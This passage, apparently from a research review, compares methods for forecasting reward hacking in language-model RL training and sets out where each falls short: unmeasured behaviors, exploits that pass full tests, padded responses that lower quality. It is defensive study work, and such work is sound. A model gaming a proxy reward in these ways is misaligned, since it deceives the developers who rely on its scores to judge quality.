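| Covariance (Wang and colleagues) | Direction and relative size of changes in features; early ranking of edits by quality | Scores from both reward models; gold rewards for the quality forecast; a past edit for absolute sizes |
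| SimHack (Deng and colleagues) | When hacking will take over; ranking of recipes by onset | Completed runs on the same problems; a reliable way to detect the hack |
| Combined policies (Hamidieh and colleagues) | Average reward and sample responses | Policies trained on other rewards from the same initial policy |

Covariance forecasts suit a developer who is choosing between reward models, because each new candidate only has to score the existing sample. However, they don't predict when a behavior will become dominant. SimHack does, but only for a fixed reward with a known loophole. Deng and colleagues varied the recipe and the size of the policy but kept the reward the same, so their results don't show whether effects learned under one reward model would carry over to another.

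Neither method can predict a behavior that the researchers didn't measure. In Wang and colleagues' runs, the late fall in quality came mostly from something outside their five features. SimHack has only three categories, so it counts an undetected exploit as an ordinary failure, or as a correct answer if the exploit also passes the full tests. If the larger policy learns a trick that never appeared in the reference runs, the simulator has no data on how that trick spreads.

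Forecasting the gold reward directly doesn't require a list of features, but it still requires examples. In the three-response example, a very large sample gives a covariance of 0.012 between the gold and proxy rewards. Removing every padded response changes it only to 0.014. An evaluator would make the same optimistic forecast either way, even though the padded responses later bring quality down. Evaluators can use importance sampling to look for a particular exploit that is still rare, but EleutherAI's early estimates were too low by orders of magnitude.

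New responses from a checkpoint may contain a behavior that nobody had listed. Recalculating covariances for the old features could still miss it, so an evaluator should also label some of the new responses and read the ones where proxy and gold reward differ most.
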